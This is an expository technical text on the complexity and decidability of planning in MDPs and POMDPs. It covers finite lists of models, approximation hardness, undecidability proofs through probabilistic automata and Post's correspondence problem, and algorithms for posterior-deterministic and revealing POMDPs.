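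Blind MDPs, in which every state gives the same observation, have this property. The mixture is another blind MDP, and a deterministic policy is a sequence of k actions. The sequence is a short certificate, so planning with a prior is in NP. For the worst case, the certificate consists of n sequences, and a linear program finds the best probabilities for mixing them. The same argument shows that planning for lists of deterministic POMDPs is in NP (see the previous section).

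A mixture of MDPs need not be an MDP, because which MDP was drawn is a hidden variable. The next table shows the consequences. Its last column applies both with a prior and in the worst case.

| Kind of model | One known model | Finite list |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Blind MDP | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Deterministic POMDP | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Semi-observable MDP | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
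| General POMDP | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In a semi-observable MDP, the agent observes either the current state, with a probability that depends on that state, or a blank. When the model is known, each observation of the state resets the agent's belief. A policy then needs only the last observed state, the time of that observation and the current time, so it fits in a short table.

Bovy and colleagues prove PSPACE-hardness even for lists of MDPs that have the same transitions and rewards and differ only in the labels the agent sees on the states. Their proof starts from the formula POMDP and gives the states for each clause their own set of labels. Each further model shifts these sets cyclically, so that the labels for clause 1 in one model are the labels for clause 2 in the next. Across the list, any set of labels can stand for any clause, so the agent cannot tell from a label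 which clause it is in.

The worst-case problem for a list of semi-observable MDPs is also PSPACE-hard, even when the models differ only in their revelation probabilities. However, the problem is in NP if every state within a model has the same revelation probability. More frequent revelations never lower the optimal value, so the worst model is the one with the lowest revelation probability, and the agent can plan for that model alone.

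### Near-optimal values

The formula construction may separate true from false formulas by as little as 1/(m · 2ᵘ). Brice and colleagues use an exponentially small difference of this kind to show that approximating the value is PSPACE-hard if the permitted error is part of the input. This leaves open whether a larger error, such as 10%, makes the problem easy.

Lusena and colleagues proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the optimal value of a blind MDP in polynomial time would imply P = NP. In their construction, each round draws one of a Boolean formula's m clauses at random, the agent sets all the variables without feedback, and the process continues only if the clause is true. If the process lasts m² rounds, the agent receives a reward of 1. If some assignment satisfies all m clauses, the agent can repeat it and the value is 1. Otherwise each round ends the process with probability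 at least 1/m, so the value is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²), which is less than e⁻ᵐ. For 20 clauses there are 400 rounds, and the value is either 1 or at most about 2 · 10⁻⁹. For large enough m, an algorithm that guaranteed a fixed fraction of the optimal value could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

For quantified formulas, Lusena and colleagues use Adi Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE, a theorem about interactive proofs. Repetition alone does not work because a false formula may fail so rarely that the process would need exponentially many rounds. Shamir's proof translates any PSPACE problem into a formula with variables that the agent and coin flips set in turn. The agent's best chance of making this formula true is either above 1 − 2⁻ᶜ or below 2⁻ᶜ, for any chosen c.

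Checking one hidden clause is now too weak a test, since a policy might make most clauses true but almost never all of them. The process must check every clause against the same assignment, but storing an assignment of n variables would take 2ⁿ states. It stores a single variable instead:

1. At the start of a round, the process draws one variable and a value for it, and hides both.
2. The agent and the coin flips set all the variables. If the hidden variable gets a different value from the hidden one, the round ends without a reward.
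3. The process goes through all the clauses, and the agent has to state the variables' values again. If the stated values make every clause true, the agent receives a reward of 2.
4. If the agent misstates the hidden variable's value, it receives nothing in this round or any later one.

An agent that changes any value in step 3 risks being caught, because it does not know which variable is hidden. Over r rounds, the optimal value is above r · (1 − 2⁻ᶜ) in one case and at most r · 2⁻ᶜ + 2n in the other. With n = 100 variables, c = 10 and r = 10,000 rounds, the optimal value is above 9,990 in the first case and below 210 in the second. A polynomial-time algorithm that always found the value to within a fixed relative error below 100% would therefore imply P = PSPACE.

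The same construction also applies to absolute error. Dividing all rewards by 2r keeps the total between 0 and 1, and the two values in the example become more than 0.499 and less than 0.011. An estimate within 0.2 of the true value would distinguish them. These results concern guarantees that hold for every POMDP, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may still do well on many POMDPs.

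Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko found an exception in 1996. If only a fixed number of states can produce each observation, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a goal to within a constant. A list of n MDPs has n hidden possibilities for each visible state, so short lists satisfy this condition.

An algorithm can approximate the optimal value by rounding the model weights to a grid after each step. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a small change in the weights changes the optimal value by at most a similar amount, so the total error over k steps is at most k times the error from one rounding. For two MDPs, 100 steps and a permitted error of 0.01, about 10,000 grid points for each visible state are enough. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of models, so this method takes polynomial time only for lists of a fixed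 length.

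## Undecidability of POMDP planning without a fixed end

Planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed. Without a fixed number of steps, no algorithm can take an arbitrary POMDP and a number q and decide whether some policy has value above q. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) for discounted rewards, undiscounted total rewards, long-run average rewards and the probability of avoiding bad states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left the question open in 1987.

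The agent in this theorem knows the POMDP exactly, so planning is undecidable even when the agent has only one possible model to consider. With discounting, an algorithm can still approximate the optimal value to any precision, and only exact comparisons are undecidable. But no algorithm can approximate the optimal undiscounted probability of reaching a goal with a guaranteed error below 1/2.

### A plan without observations is a word

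The proof needs only blind POMDPs, where the agent observes nothing and a deterministic policy is a fixed sequence of actions. Such a POMDP is a probabilistic automaton, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. The automaton reads a word letter by letter, moves between finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the letter, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state. Letters correspond to actions and words to plans, as Fijalkow (2017) explains in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*.

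We can turn an automaton into a planning problem by adding an action "stop" that leads from every accepting state to a goal and from every other state to a dead end. If the agent plays the word w and then stops, it reaches the goal with the probability that the automaton accepts w. If it never stops, it never reaches the goal. Choosing a plan at random averages the plans' probabilities of reaching the goal, so the result can exceed q only if some plan's probability does. So some policy reaches the goal with probability above q exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above q.

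Deciding whether there is such a word is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved it undecidable in 1969. Rote (2024) traces the history in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* and finds that later authors almost always credit a 1971 book by Azaria Paz instead.

### An automaton that reads binary numbers

The proof uses a small automaton with two states, "off" and "on". It starts off and accepts if it ends on. Reading a 1 turns it on with probability 1/2 if it is off and has no effect if it is on. Reading a 0 turns it off with probability 1/2 if it is on and has no effect if it is off. If x is the probability that it is on, reading the bit b changes x to

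(x + b)/2.

The bits 1, 1, 0 give the probabilities 1/2, 3/4 and 3/8, which are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.011 in binary. Each new bit goes directly after the point and shifts the others to the right, so the probability's binary digits are the whole word in reverse.

Suppose an agent can read a 1 or stop at each step. Stopping after n ones gives 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the optimal value is 1, but no policy attains it because reading one more 1 before stopping always helps. An optimal policy therefore need not exist without discounting. Choosing the best action step by step can also fail badly, because reading another 1 never lowers the value still available, but an agent that always does so never stops and never reaches the goal.

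Discounting removes this problem. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the value of n ones followed by a stop is 0.9ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is largest at n = 3, where it is about 0.64.

### Post's correspondence problem

The proof translates a known undecidable problem into a question about automata. Post's correspondence problem starts from a finite list of pairs of words, such as:

| Pair | First word | Second word |
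|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The task is to decide whether there is a nonempty sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, in which the first words join to form the same string as the second words. For this list, the sequence A, C, B, C is a match because both strings are 101110011.

An algorithm can find a match by trying all sequences in order of length, but it can't always tell when none exists. The pairs can encode a Turing machine so that both strings describe its successive configurations, with one string a step ahead of the other. The shorter string can catch up only if the machine halts. As Rote reports, Turlough Neary showed in 2015 that five pairs are enough for undecidability.

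### From matching words to a threshold

The following steps turn a list of pairs into an automaton that accepts some word with probability above 1/5 exactly when the list has a match. The first four steps follow a 2010 proof by Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj, and the fifth uses an idea from Nasu and Honda.

1. **Code the words.** Put a 1 before every bit, so that 0 becomes 10 and 1 becomes 11. Without this step, the two-state automaton would give the words 1 and 01 the same probability, 1/2. Coded words start with a 1, and different coded words give different probabilities.
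2. **Read whole words.** Build a version of the two-state automaton whose letters are the pairs. On letter A it processes all the bits of A's first word in a single move, and so on. Let φ(s) be the probability that it is on after the sequence s. A second automaton does the same with the second words, and ψ(s) is its probability. Then φ(s) = ψ(s) exactly when the two strings are equal.
3. **Combine the two.** Toss a fair coin at the start to choose one of these automata. Accept if the automaton for the first words ends on, or if the one for the second words ends off. With d = φ(s) − ψ(s), the probability of accepting is ½ + ½d.
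4. **Run two copies.** Let two independent copies of the combined automaton read the same sequence, and accept if the first copy accepts and the second does not. The probability is (½ + ½d)(½ − ½d) = ¼ − ¼d². It equals 1/4 for a match and is lower for every other nonempty sequence.
5. **Add a tiny bonus.** Let L be the length of the longest coded word and let g = 4⁻ᴸ. After n letters, φ and ψ are multiples of 2^(−nL), so d² is at least gⁿ unless d is 0. Build a bonus automaton that starts in an accepting state, stays there with probability g at each letter and otherwise moves to a rejecting state for good. It accepts a sequence of n letters with probability gⁿ. At the start, choose the automaton from step 4 with probability 4/5 and the bonus automaton with probability 1/5.
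6. **Exclude the empty sequence.** Begin in a new rejecting state and make all the initial random choices when the first letter arrives.

The final automaton accepts a nonempty sequence s of n letters with probability

B(s) = (1 − d² + gⁿ)/5.

For a match, this value is above 1/5. Otherwise d² is at least gⁿ, so the value is at most 1/5. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem.

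The automaton has 19 states: the start state, 16 from step 4 and two for the bonus. In the example, L is 6 and g is 1/4096. The single letter A gives φ = 3/4 and ψ = 55/64, so the quantity B is about 0.198. The match ACBC makes this quantity exceed 0.2, but only by about 7 · 10⁻¹⁶.

For the automata from step 4, it is undecidable whether some word is accepted with probability at least 1/4. The fifth step is still necessary because these automata never accept a word with probability above 1/4, whatever the list of pairs, so the answer to the strict version of the question is always no. Fijalkow's survey infers that the strict version is undecidable because the "at least" and "equal to" versions are, but Rote points out that this inference is invalid.

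The theorem also implies that no computable function of the POMDP and the threshold can bound the length of the shortest plan that exceeds the threshold. With such a bound, an algorithm could try every plan up to that length and decide whether any plan exceeds the threshold, which the theorem shows is impossible.

### Discounted rewards

A small change to the rewards carries the result over to discounting. Let the steps have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, with a rational γ between 0 and 1, and write λ for the threshold 1/5. Pay the agent λ(1 − γ) for every letter. When it stops, pay it 1 in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, with no rewards after that. A word w of n letters and then a stop are worth

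λ(1 − γⁿ) + γⁿ · B(w) = λ + γⁿ · (B(w) − λ).

An agent that never stops earns exactly λ, so some policy earns more than λ if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. The threshold problem is therefore undecidable for discounted rewards too. Dividing by the total weight, as in the definition of value, rescales both sides equally. With γ = 0.9, the agent in the example earns 0.02 per letter, and playing the match raises its total of 0.2 by less than 5 · 10⁻¹⁶.

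In *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, Chatterjee (2009) proved the closely related result that threshold problems remain undecidable for automata in which every letter has a positive chance of ending the run. Discounting by γ has the same effect as ending the process with probability 1 − γ at every step.

The optimal value can still be approximated. Value iteration computes the best reward over one step, then over two, and so on, and it can stop at the effective horizon, which is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01. Fijalkow and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty as one of scale. For a list of pairs without a match, the estimates in the construction above converge to the threshold, so no finite number of steps rules out a slightly higher value.

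Near-optimal actions are computable in the same way, but exactly optimal ones are not, no matter how an algorithm breaks ties. For each program n, we can construct two lists of pairs. The first has a match exactly when program n outputs 0 on input n, and the second exactly when it outputs 1. The agent's first action, α or β, determines which of the two discounted games it plays. If the program outputs 0, only α is optimal, and if it outputs 1, only β is. An algorithm that returned an optimal first action for every POMDP would therefore separate the recursively inseparable sets described in the section on computable environments, which is impossible.

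The abstract of the 1999 paper does not distinguish exact comparison from approximation. It lists discounted rewards among the undecidable cases and adds that the results "apply to corresponding approximation problems as well". This is false for discounted rewards, because value iteration can approximate the optimal value. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) limits the claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives.

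Even the 2003 wording is too broad if it includes the probability of avoiding bad states forever. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result that an algorithm can approximate this probability in every POMDP. Chatterjee had already shown that its threshold problem is undecidable. The same two results hold for discounted reward.

### The probability of reaching a goal

The proof that uses Post's problem relies on extremely small differences in probability. Ignoring these differences makes planning decidable for discounted rewards, but not for the probability of reaching a goal, because a construction by Gimbert and Oualhadj turns a tiny advantage into near-certain success.

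First move the cut-off from 1/5 to 1/2, by accepting automatically with probability 3/8 and otherwise running the automaton B. Let x(u) be the new probability of accepting the word u. The planning problem now proceeds in rounds:

- At the start of a round, a fair coin that the agent cannot see puts the process on a winning or a losing side.
- The agent enters words one after another and marks the end of each. On the winning side, the process stays there if the automaton accepts the word. On the losing side, it stays there if the automaton rejects the word. In all other cases the round becomes void.
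- The agent then takes the action "check". This leads to the goal from the winning side, to a dead end from the losing side and to a new round if the round is void.

If the agent enters the words u₁, …, uₙ, it wins the round with probability ½ · x(u₁) · … · x(uₙ) and loses it with probability ½ · (1 − x(u₁)) · … · (1 − x(uₙ)). If x(u) is at most 1/2 for every word u, winning is never more likely than losing, so the agent reaches the goal with probability at most 1/2.

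If x(u) is above 1/2 for some word u, the agent can bring its probability of reaching the goal as close to 1 as it likes by repeating u enough times in each round and playing enough rounds. For example, if x(u) = 0.6 and the agent enters u ten times in each round, it wins a round with probability 0.003 and loses it with probability 0.00005. It therefore wins about 98% of the rounds that are not void, and about 1,500 rounds give a 99% chance that at least one is not void.

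The optimal value is thus 1 if the list of pairs has a match and at most 1/2 if it has none. The plans can be very long. In the example, x exceeds 1/2 by 2⁻⁵¹, so the agent must repeat the match about 2.6 · 10¹⁵ times in each round to make winning a hundred times as likely as losing.

Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, lets the coin be biased. If the coin selects the winning side with probability p, the value is either 1 or at most p, and p can be arbitrarily small, so no algorithm can approximate the value of every POMDP to within any fixed error c below 1/2. The threshold cannot be raised above 1/2, because an algorithm that always answers 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2.

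Because of the same gap, no algorithm can return a near-optimal first action for every POMDP, even with a tolerance close to 1. Let α and β again lead to two games, one for each output of program n, but now with the goal-reaching rules. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one at most p. The difficulty comes from having to commit to a choice. If the agent can wait without penalty before it chooses, a program can search for a match in the meantime and play it once it finds one, without knowing the value in advance.

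### Checking a computation with coin flips

Two decades earlier, Condon and Lipton (1989) had obtained a gap of this kind directly from the halting problem in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*. Madani and colleagues used their construction for planning.

The proof uses two-counter machines, which can simulate any computer program. The agent's plan is a written record of a computation that halts, listing the machine's state and the values of both counters at every step. An ordinary finite automaton can check that the states follow the machine's rules, but it cannot check the counters because their values may be too large for it to store.

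Coin flips can make up for the missing memory. Suppose the automaton has to compare i and j while it reads i copies of the letter a and then j copies of b. In Rote's version it flips four coins:

- For the verdict "different", it flips one coin twice for each a and another coin twice for each b.
- For the verdict "same", it flips two further coins once for each letter of either kind.

A verdict scores if at least one of its coins shows only heads, and it wins if it scores and the other does not. If i = j, the automaton flips every coin 2i times, so both verdicts are equally likely to win. If i = 10 and j = 22, for example, it flips the first coin for "different" 20 times, and that coin shows only heads with probability 2⁻²⁰. It flips each coin for "same" 32 times, so "same" scores with probability at most 2⁻³¹. "Different" is therefore at least 2¹¹ times as likely to win. The automaton also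 tracks i − j modulo 12, which detects every difference smaller than 12.

The automaton compares each counter value with the next in this way, and counts a record as correct if "same" wins every comparison and as incorrect if "different" wins every comparison. Nearly always, neither happens, so the agent has to submit the record repeatedly. The automaton accepts as soon as it counts a record as correct and rejects once it has counted ten as incorrect.

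If the machine halts, the agent can submit a true record, for which correct and incorrect verdicts are equally likely. The chance of ten incorrect verdicts before the first correct one is then 2⁻¹⁰, so with enough repetitions the automaton accepts with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record contains an error and the automaton rejects every plan with probability at least 0.99. Rote estimates that a computation of m steps takes about 5 · 4^(m²) repetitions, which is about 8 · 10⁶⁰ for ten steps.

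Fijalkow and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can distinguish POMDPs in which the highest probability of reaching the target is above 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3.

### Levels in the arithmetical hierarchy

Assume rewards are never negative. Let V be the optimal value and Vₖ the best value obtainable from the first k steps alone. Each Vₖ is computable, and the values never decrease as k grows. They converge to V, both for discounted rewards and for the probability of reaching a goal. So V > q exactly when Vₖ > q for some k, which is a Σ⁰₁ condition. The reduction from the halting problem through Post's correspondence problem shows that deciding whether V > q is Σ⁰₁-complete.

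With discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after the first k steps add at most γᵏ to the normalised value, so Vₖ + γᵏ is an upper bound that also converges to V. When the objective is instead to reach a goal, no algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge to V in every POMDP. Combined with the lower bounds, such bounds would let an algorithm approximate V to any precision, which is impossible in general.

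| Task, with the POMDP as input | Discounted reward | Probability of reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether V is above q | Σ⁰₁-complete | Σ⁰₁-complete |
| Decide whether V is below q | in Σ⁰₁ | in Σ⁰₂, not in Σ⁰₁ |
| Approximate V | computable | lower semicomputable, not computable |
| Choose a near-optimal first action | computable | limit computable, not computable |
| Choose an exactly optimal first action | limit computable, not computable | not computable |

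The discounted column matches the results for a single computable measure. In the other column, the value is limit computable, as it is for AIXI, although each POMDP is a finite table of fractions. An agent with no deadline can use even such a simple environment to check a computation of any length.

### Long-run averages and certain success

Chatterjee's results also cover long-run average reward. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, its expected average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal, so threshold and approximation problems are no easier for average reward than for reachability.

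Requiring success with probability 1 can make the problem decidable. Whether a policy is certain to reach a goal depends on which transitions are possible but not on their exact probabilities. The agent can therefore plan with the set of states it might be in, and a POMDP with ten states has only 1,023 such sets. In the two-state automaton above, every plan fails with positive probability, so no plan meets this requirement. The automaton's value is still 1, and the construction with rounds shows that whether the value is 1 is undecidable in general.

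The next table combines results from *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) and *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013). EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length. A finite-memory policy is one that a finite automaton can carry out.

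| Is there a policy that … | Any policy | Finite-memory policies |
|---|---|---|
| visits a target infinitely often with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| visits a target infinitely often with positive probability | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| visits bad states only finitely often with probability 1 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| visits bad states only finitely often with positive probability | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
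| has a long-run average reward of 1 with probability 1 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| has a long-run average above a given number below 1, with probability 1 | undecidable | undecidable |
| achieves any of these goals with probability above a given number between 0 and 1 | undecidable | undecidable |

Reaching a goal once is a special case of the first row, because the process can stay at the goal forever after arriving.

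Unlimited memory makes some of these questions harder because it lets a policy use longer and longer plans whose success probabilities approach 1. Chatterjee and Chmelík use this to show that whether a policy can achieve an average reward of 1 is undecidable, starting from the undecidability of whether an automaton has value 1. Threshold questions remain undecidable even with finite memory, because the plans in the proof are finite words, which finite-memory policies can carry out.

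### What the theorem implies for one fixed POMDP

The theorem rules out a general method, but it does not show that any particular POMDP is unsolvable. For a single POMDP, starting belief and threshold, the question is trivially decidable, as explained at the start. For each ε > 0, there is also a finite plan that comes within ε of the highest probability of reaching the goal.

Rote constructs an automaton with seven states, six letters and fixed transition probabilities, and the input to the decision problem is the starting belief. No algorithm can decide, for every starting belief, whether this automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/7. The proof uses a version of the Post correspondence problem in which all the words are fixed except one, and the starting belief encodes that word.

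An agent can also reach such a belief through its own actions, although Rote does not take this step. In the construction, joining words corresponds to combining the automaton's moves, so extra actions can spell out the variable word one letter at a time before the game begins. This gives a single POMDP for which no algorithm can decide, after every history, whether the agent can still reach the goal with probability above 1/7.

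The rounds that amplify small advantages do not work for a fixed automaton, because they build the starting belief into the transition probabilities. Rote's result for a fixed automaton therefore concerns exact thresholds and does not rule out approximation.

Six states and four letters are enough for undecidability if the agent may receive a different reward for stopping in each state. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that the emptiness problem is decidable for two states. In 2024 Rote left the cases of three to five states open and expected that proving undecidability there would need a completely different approach, because joining pairs of words and testing them for equality seems to need at least six dimensions.

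## POMDP classes in which long-run planning can be solved

When the agent has no time limit, no algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP. An algorithm can do this for a finite list of MDPs with a prior. If the agent learns which MDP is the true one, that knowledge stays correct, whereas the hidden state of a general POMDP can keep changing unseen. The problem is also solvable if the agent is occasionally told the state or has a fixed limit on its memory.

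### Hidden information that the agent cannot lose

Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, but once an agent knows the current state, it will know every later state too. The number of states that the agent considers possible can't increase, because each has at most one successor after a given action and observation.

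A list of MDPs with a prior has this property. Its hidden state is a pair (i, q), where i is the index of the true MDP and q is that MDP's current state. The agent sees the next q, and i never changes. Deterministic POMDPs also have the property, but they are easier because the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, whereas with a list of MDPs it can reach infinitely many.

A standard example is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening correctly indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85. In the episodic version, the goal is to open the door without the tiger, and opening either door ends the game. The tiger does not move while the agent listens, so this version is posterior-deterministic. In the original version, after the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and the game continues,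 so this version is not posterior-deterministic.

With an even prior, the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The probability that the tiger is on the side heard more often is 0.85 with a lead of one, 0.970 with a lead of two and 0.995 with a lead of three. Without discounting, the agent loses nothing by listening longer, so the optimal value is 1. No policy attains this value, because the agent can never be certain where the tiger is.

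Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of reaching the goal to within any ε > 0, for any posterior-deterministic POMDP and starting belief.

### Unfolding the tree of beliefs

The obvious method is to unfold the tree of beliefs to depth n and compute two bounds on the optimal value. The lower bound counts only futures that have already reached the goal. The upper bound also counts every undecided future as a success. The lower bound converges to the optimal value in any POMDP, but the upper bound may not. Suppose the safe door leads to the goal only 80% of the time. The optimal value is then 0.8, but the agent can listen for all n steps and leave the outcome undecided, so the upper bound is 1 for every n.

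The algorithm therefore looks for regions in which the agent can stay. The support of a belief is the set of states that have positive probability under it. A region, which Fijalkow and colleagues call a support end component, consists of some supports and some permitted actions for each. An agent that takes only permitted actions never leaves the region and can get from any support in it to any other. In the Tiger problem, the support {tiger left, tiger right} with the action "listen" is a region.

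All supports in a region have the same size, since the size can never increase and the agent can always return. Each history inside the region therefore pairs the possible starting states one to one with the possible current states. To learn the current state, the agent only has to learn the starting state.

Two starting states are distinguishable if, after some history inside the region, they give an observation different probabilities. An agent that keeps choosing permitted actions at random learns which of them is wrong, for the following reasons:

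1. The posterior probability of each starting state converges along almost every history. It is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, and it stays between 0 and 1.
2. Each observation multiplies the ratio of the two posteriors by the ratio of the probabilities that the two states gave to it. Only finitely many such factors exist, because the POMDP is finite.
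3. If both posteriors converged to positive numbers, the factors would converge to 1, so they would all equal 1 from some point on. But informative observations, whose factors differ from 1, keep occurring. At least one posterior must converge to 0.

The agent can thus become as confident as it likes about which class of indistinguishable states contains the true one. Since it has no deadline, it loses nothing by learning this first. The value of a belief b with such a support is therefore

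V(b) = Σ P(C) · V(b given C),

where the sum runs over the classes C. The algorithm splits the belief accordingly and continues with smaller supports. In the Tiger problem with the 80% door, this gives ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.8, and the tree ends three levels below the root.

If all the states in each support are indistinguishable, observations only move the probabilities to other states, without changing their values. With |Q| states, at most |Q|! beliefs can then occur. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so the algorithm lists these beliefs and the actions that leave the region, and picks the best exit. If listening gave random answers in the original episodic game, the belief would stay at ½ and the best exit would be to open either door, which has value 0.5.

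The algorithm must also handle states whose probability keeps falling but never reaches 0. Suppose that a tiger on the left roars with probability ½ each time the agent listens, and a tiger on the right never roars. A roar would show that the tiger is on the left, so the agent cannot be sure that both possibilities will remain, and the support does not belong to a region. Repeated silence lowers the probability of "left" from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. The algorithm removes any state whose probability is below ε/(2|Q|). For the four states of this game (the two positions of the tiger, the goal and a dead end) and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.0125, and the algorithm removes "left" after seven silences. It removes states at most |Q| times along a branch, so the total error from removals is at most ε/2.

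To prove that the bounds converge, Fijalkow and colleagues consider a part of the tree in which the algorithm never splits a belief, removes a probability or reaches a known outcome. If this part were deep enough, its actions would form a region larger than the largest region, which is impossible. One of these three events must therefore occur within 2^(|Q|+1) levels, with at least some fixed probability. By repeating the argument, they show that the unresolved part of the tree shrinks geometrically.

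### Running time and exact comparisons

The proof guarantees the required precision at a depth that is doubly exponential in the input length, so the size of the tree and the running time may be triply exponential. For the episodic Tiger problem with ε = 0.1, the general formula gives a depth of more than 10⁹⁰ levels, although the tree ends after three. Fijalkow and colleagues know of no matching lower bound, so a much faster algorithm may exist.

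The theorem does not settle the exact threshold problem, because approximating the optimal value cannot establish that it equals the threshold. For a single MDP with rational probabilities, the optimal value is rational and an algorithm can compute it exactly, but for a prior over two MDPs, the optimal value may be irrational.

For example, let an agent draw balls from an urn, with a chance of ½ before each draw that the game stops. A ball is red with probability 0.6 in model 1 and 0.4 in model 2, and is otherwise blue. When the game stops, the agent has to guess the model. Under an even prior, the best policy guesses according to the majority colour, and it is right with probability

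½ + 1/(4√19) ≈ 0.557.

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018; first published in 2014) uses a similar game to show that an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. One colour's lead can grow without bound, and a policy with finite memory eventually loses track of it.

Comparing the value with a threshold can also be hard when the game has a fixed length and the list contains only two MDPs. The following proof adapts a construction by Raskin and Sankur. Given whole numbers v₁, …, vₙ, all at least 2, with product V, it is NP-hard to decide whether they can be split into two groups with equal products.

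- At step i, the agent assigns vᵢ to group 1 or group 2.
- If the group's number is that of the true model, the process continues with probability 1/vᵢ and otherwise moves to the goal. If not, the process always continues.
- An agent that has not reached the goal after n steps fails.

If the groups have products G₁ and G₂, the agent fails with probability 1/G₁ in model 1 and 1/G₂ in model 2. Under an even prior, its overall probability of failure is the average of the two. Since G₁ · G₂ = V, this average is at least 1/√V, with equality only if G₁ = G₂. The optimal value is therefore at least 1 − 1/√V exactly when an equal division exists. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6, the groups {2, 3} and {6} give the value 5/6, and every other division gives less.

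Raskin and Sankur intended their construction for the worst-case problem and made lasting all n steps the goal. With that goal, a single coin flip that puts all the numbers in one group or the other reaches their threshold even if no equal division exists, so the proof fails. Reversing the goal repairs the proof, and it follows from the same averages that the worst-case problem is NP-hard.

### Near-certain success in every model

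Raskin and Sankur introduced multi-environment MDPs to find policies that work in every model on a list, without a prior. For lists of two models, they distinguished two strong requirements. The first is that a single policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in both models. The second is that, for every ε > 0, some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in both, so the worst-case value is 1.

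Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate the difference with two card games. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The agent can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes before naming the missing card. It can be right with probability 1 if it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average.

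In the second game, the deck contains an extra copy of one card, and the agent must name that card. The agent can never be certain, but naming the most frequent card after many draws succeeds with probability close to 1. Under an even prior, each appearance of a card doubles its posterior weight relative to the others. If one card has appeared at least ten more times than every other card, its posterior probability is above 95%.

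Raskin and Sankur give an explicit number of observations that is enough to tell two models apart. If an event has probability 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other, and the agent can keep observing without leaving the region, 231 observations identify the true model with an error of at most 1%, whichever model is true. For an error of at most ε, the number grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and with the inverse square of the difference between the two probabilities.

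They also found polynomial-time algorithms for both requirements when there are two models. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that deciding whether the worst-case value is 1 is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number of models and takes polynomial time when that number is fixed. Deterministic policies with exponentially many memory states suffice for this task. The results extend to parity objectives, which specify what may happen infinitely often.

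These results also apply to an agent with a prior. If the smallest prior weight is w and a policy fails with average probability δ, it fails with probability at most δ/w in each model. The Bayes-optimal value is therefore 1 exactly when the worst-case value is 1. Deciding whether the value is 1 is thus PSPACE-complete for lists of MDPs with a prior, though the exact threshold problem for them remains unsettled in general. For general POMDPs, deciding whether the value is 1 is undecidable.

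For worst-case values below 1, Chatterjee and colleagues give an approximation algorithm that uses doubly exponential memory. The method of Fijalkow and colleagues can also be used to approximate these values, though neither paper does this. By the minimax theorem, the worst-case value equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value over all priors, and a small change in the prior changes the Bayes-optimal value only slightly. An algorithm can therefore approximate the Bayes-optimal value for each prior in a fine grid and take the lowest result.

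### POMDPs that sometimes reveal the state

A POMDP is revealing if, on every visit to a state, the agent has a positive chance of learning exactly which state it is in. The agent may later lose track of the state, which cannot happen in a posterior-deterministic POMDP, but it can count on learning the state again. A list of MDPs is usually not revealing, because no observation identifies the true model.

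Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, proved that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in exponential time. They first add a requirement that the agent must know that it has reached the goal. The proof then has three main steps:

1. After any history, some action preserves the best probability of success. The paper calls such actions reliable.
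2. An agent that chooses among reliable actions at random has at least a fixed chance, within a fixed number of steps, of learning that it has reached the goal or can no longer do so. The probability that the outcome is still open therefore shrinks geometrically.
3. A finite horizon is then enough for any required precision, and the algorithm approximates the finite-horizon value by calculating it at a finite set of beliefs.

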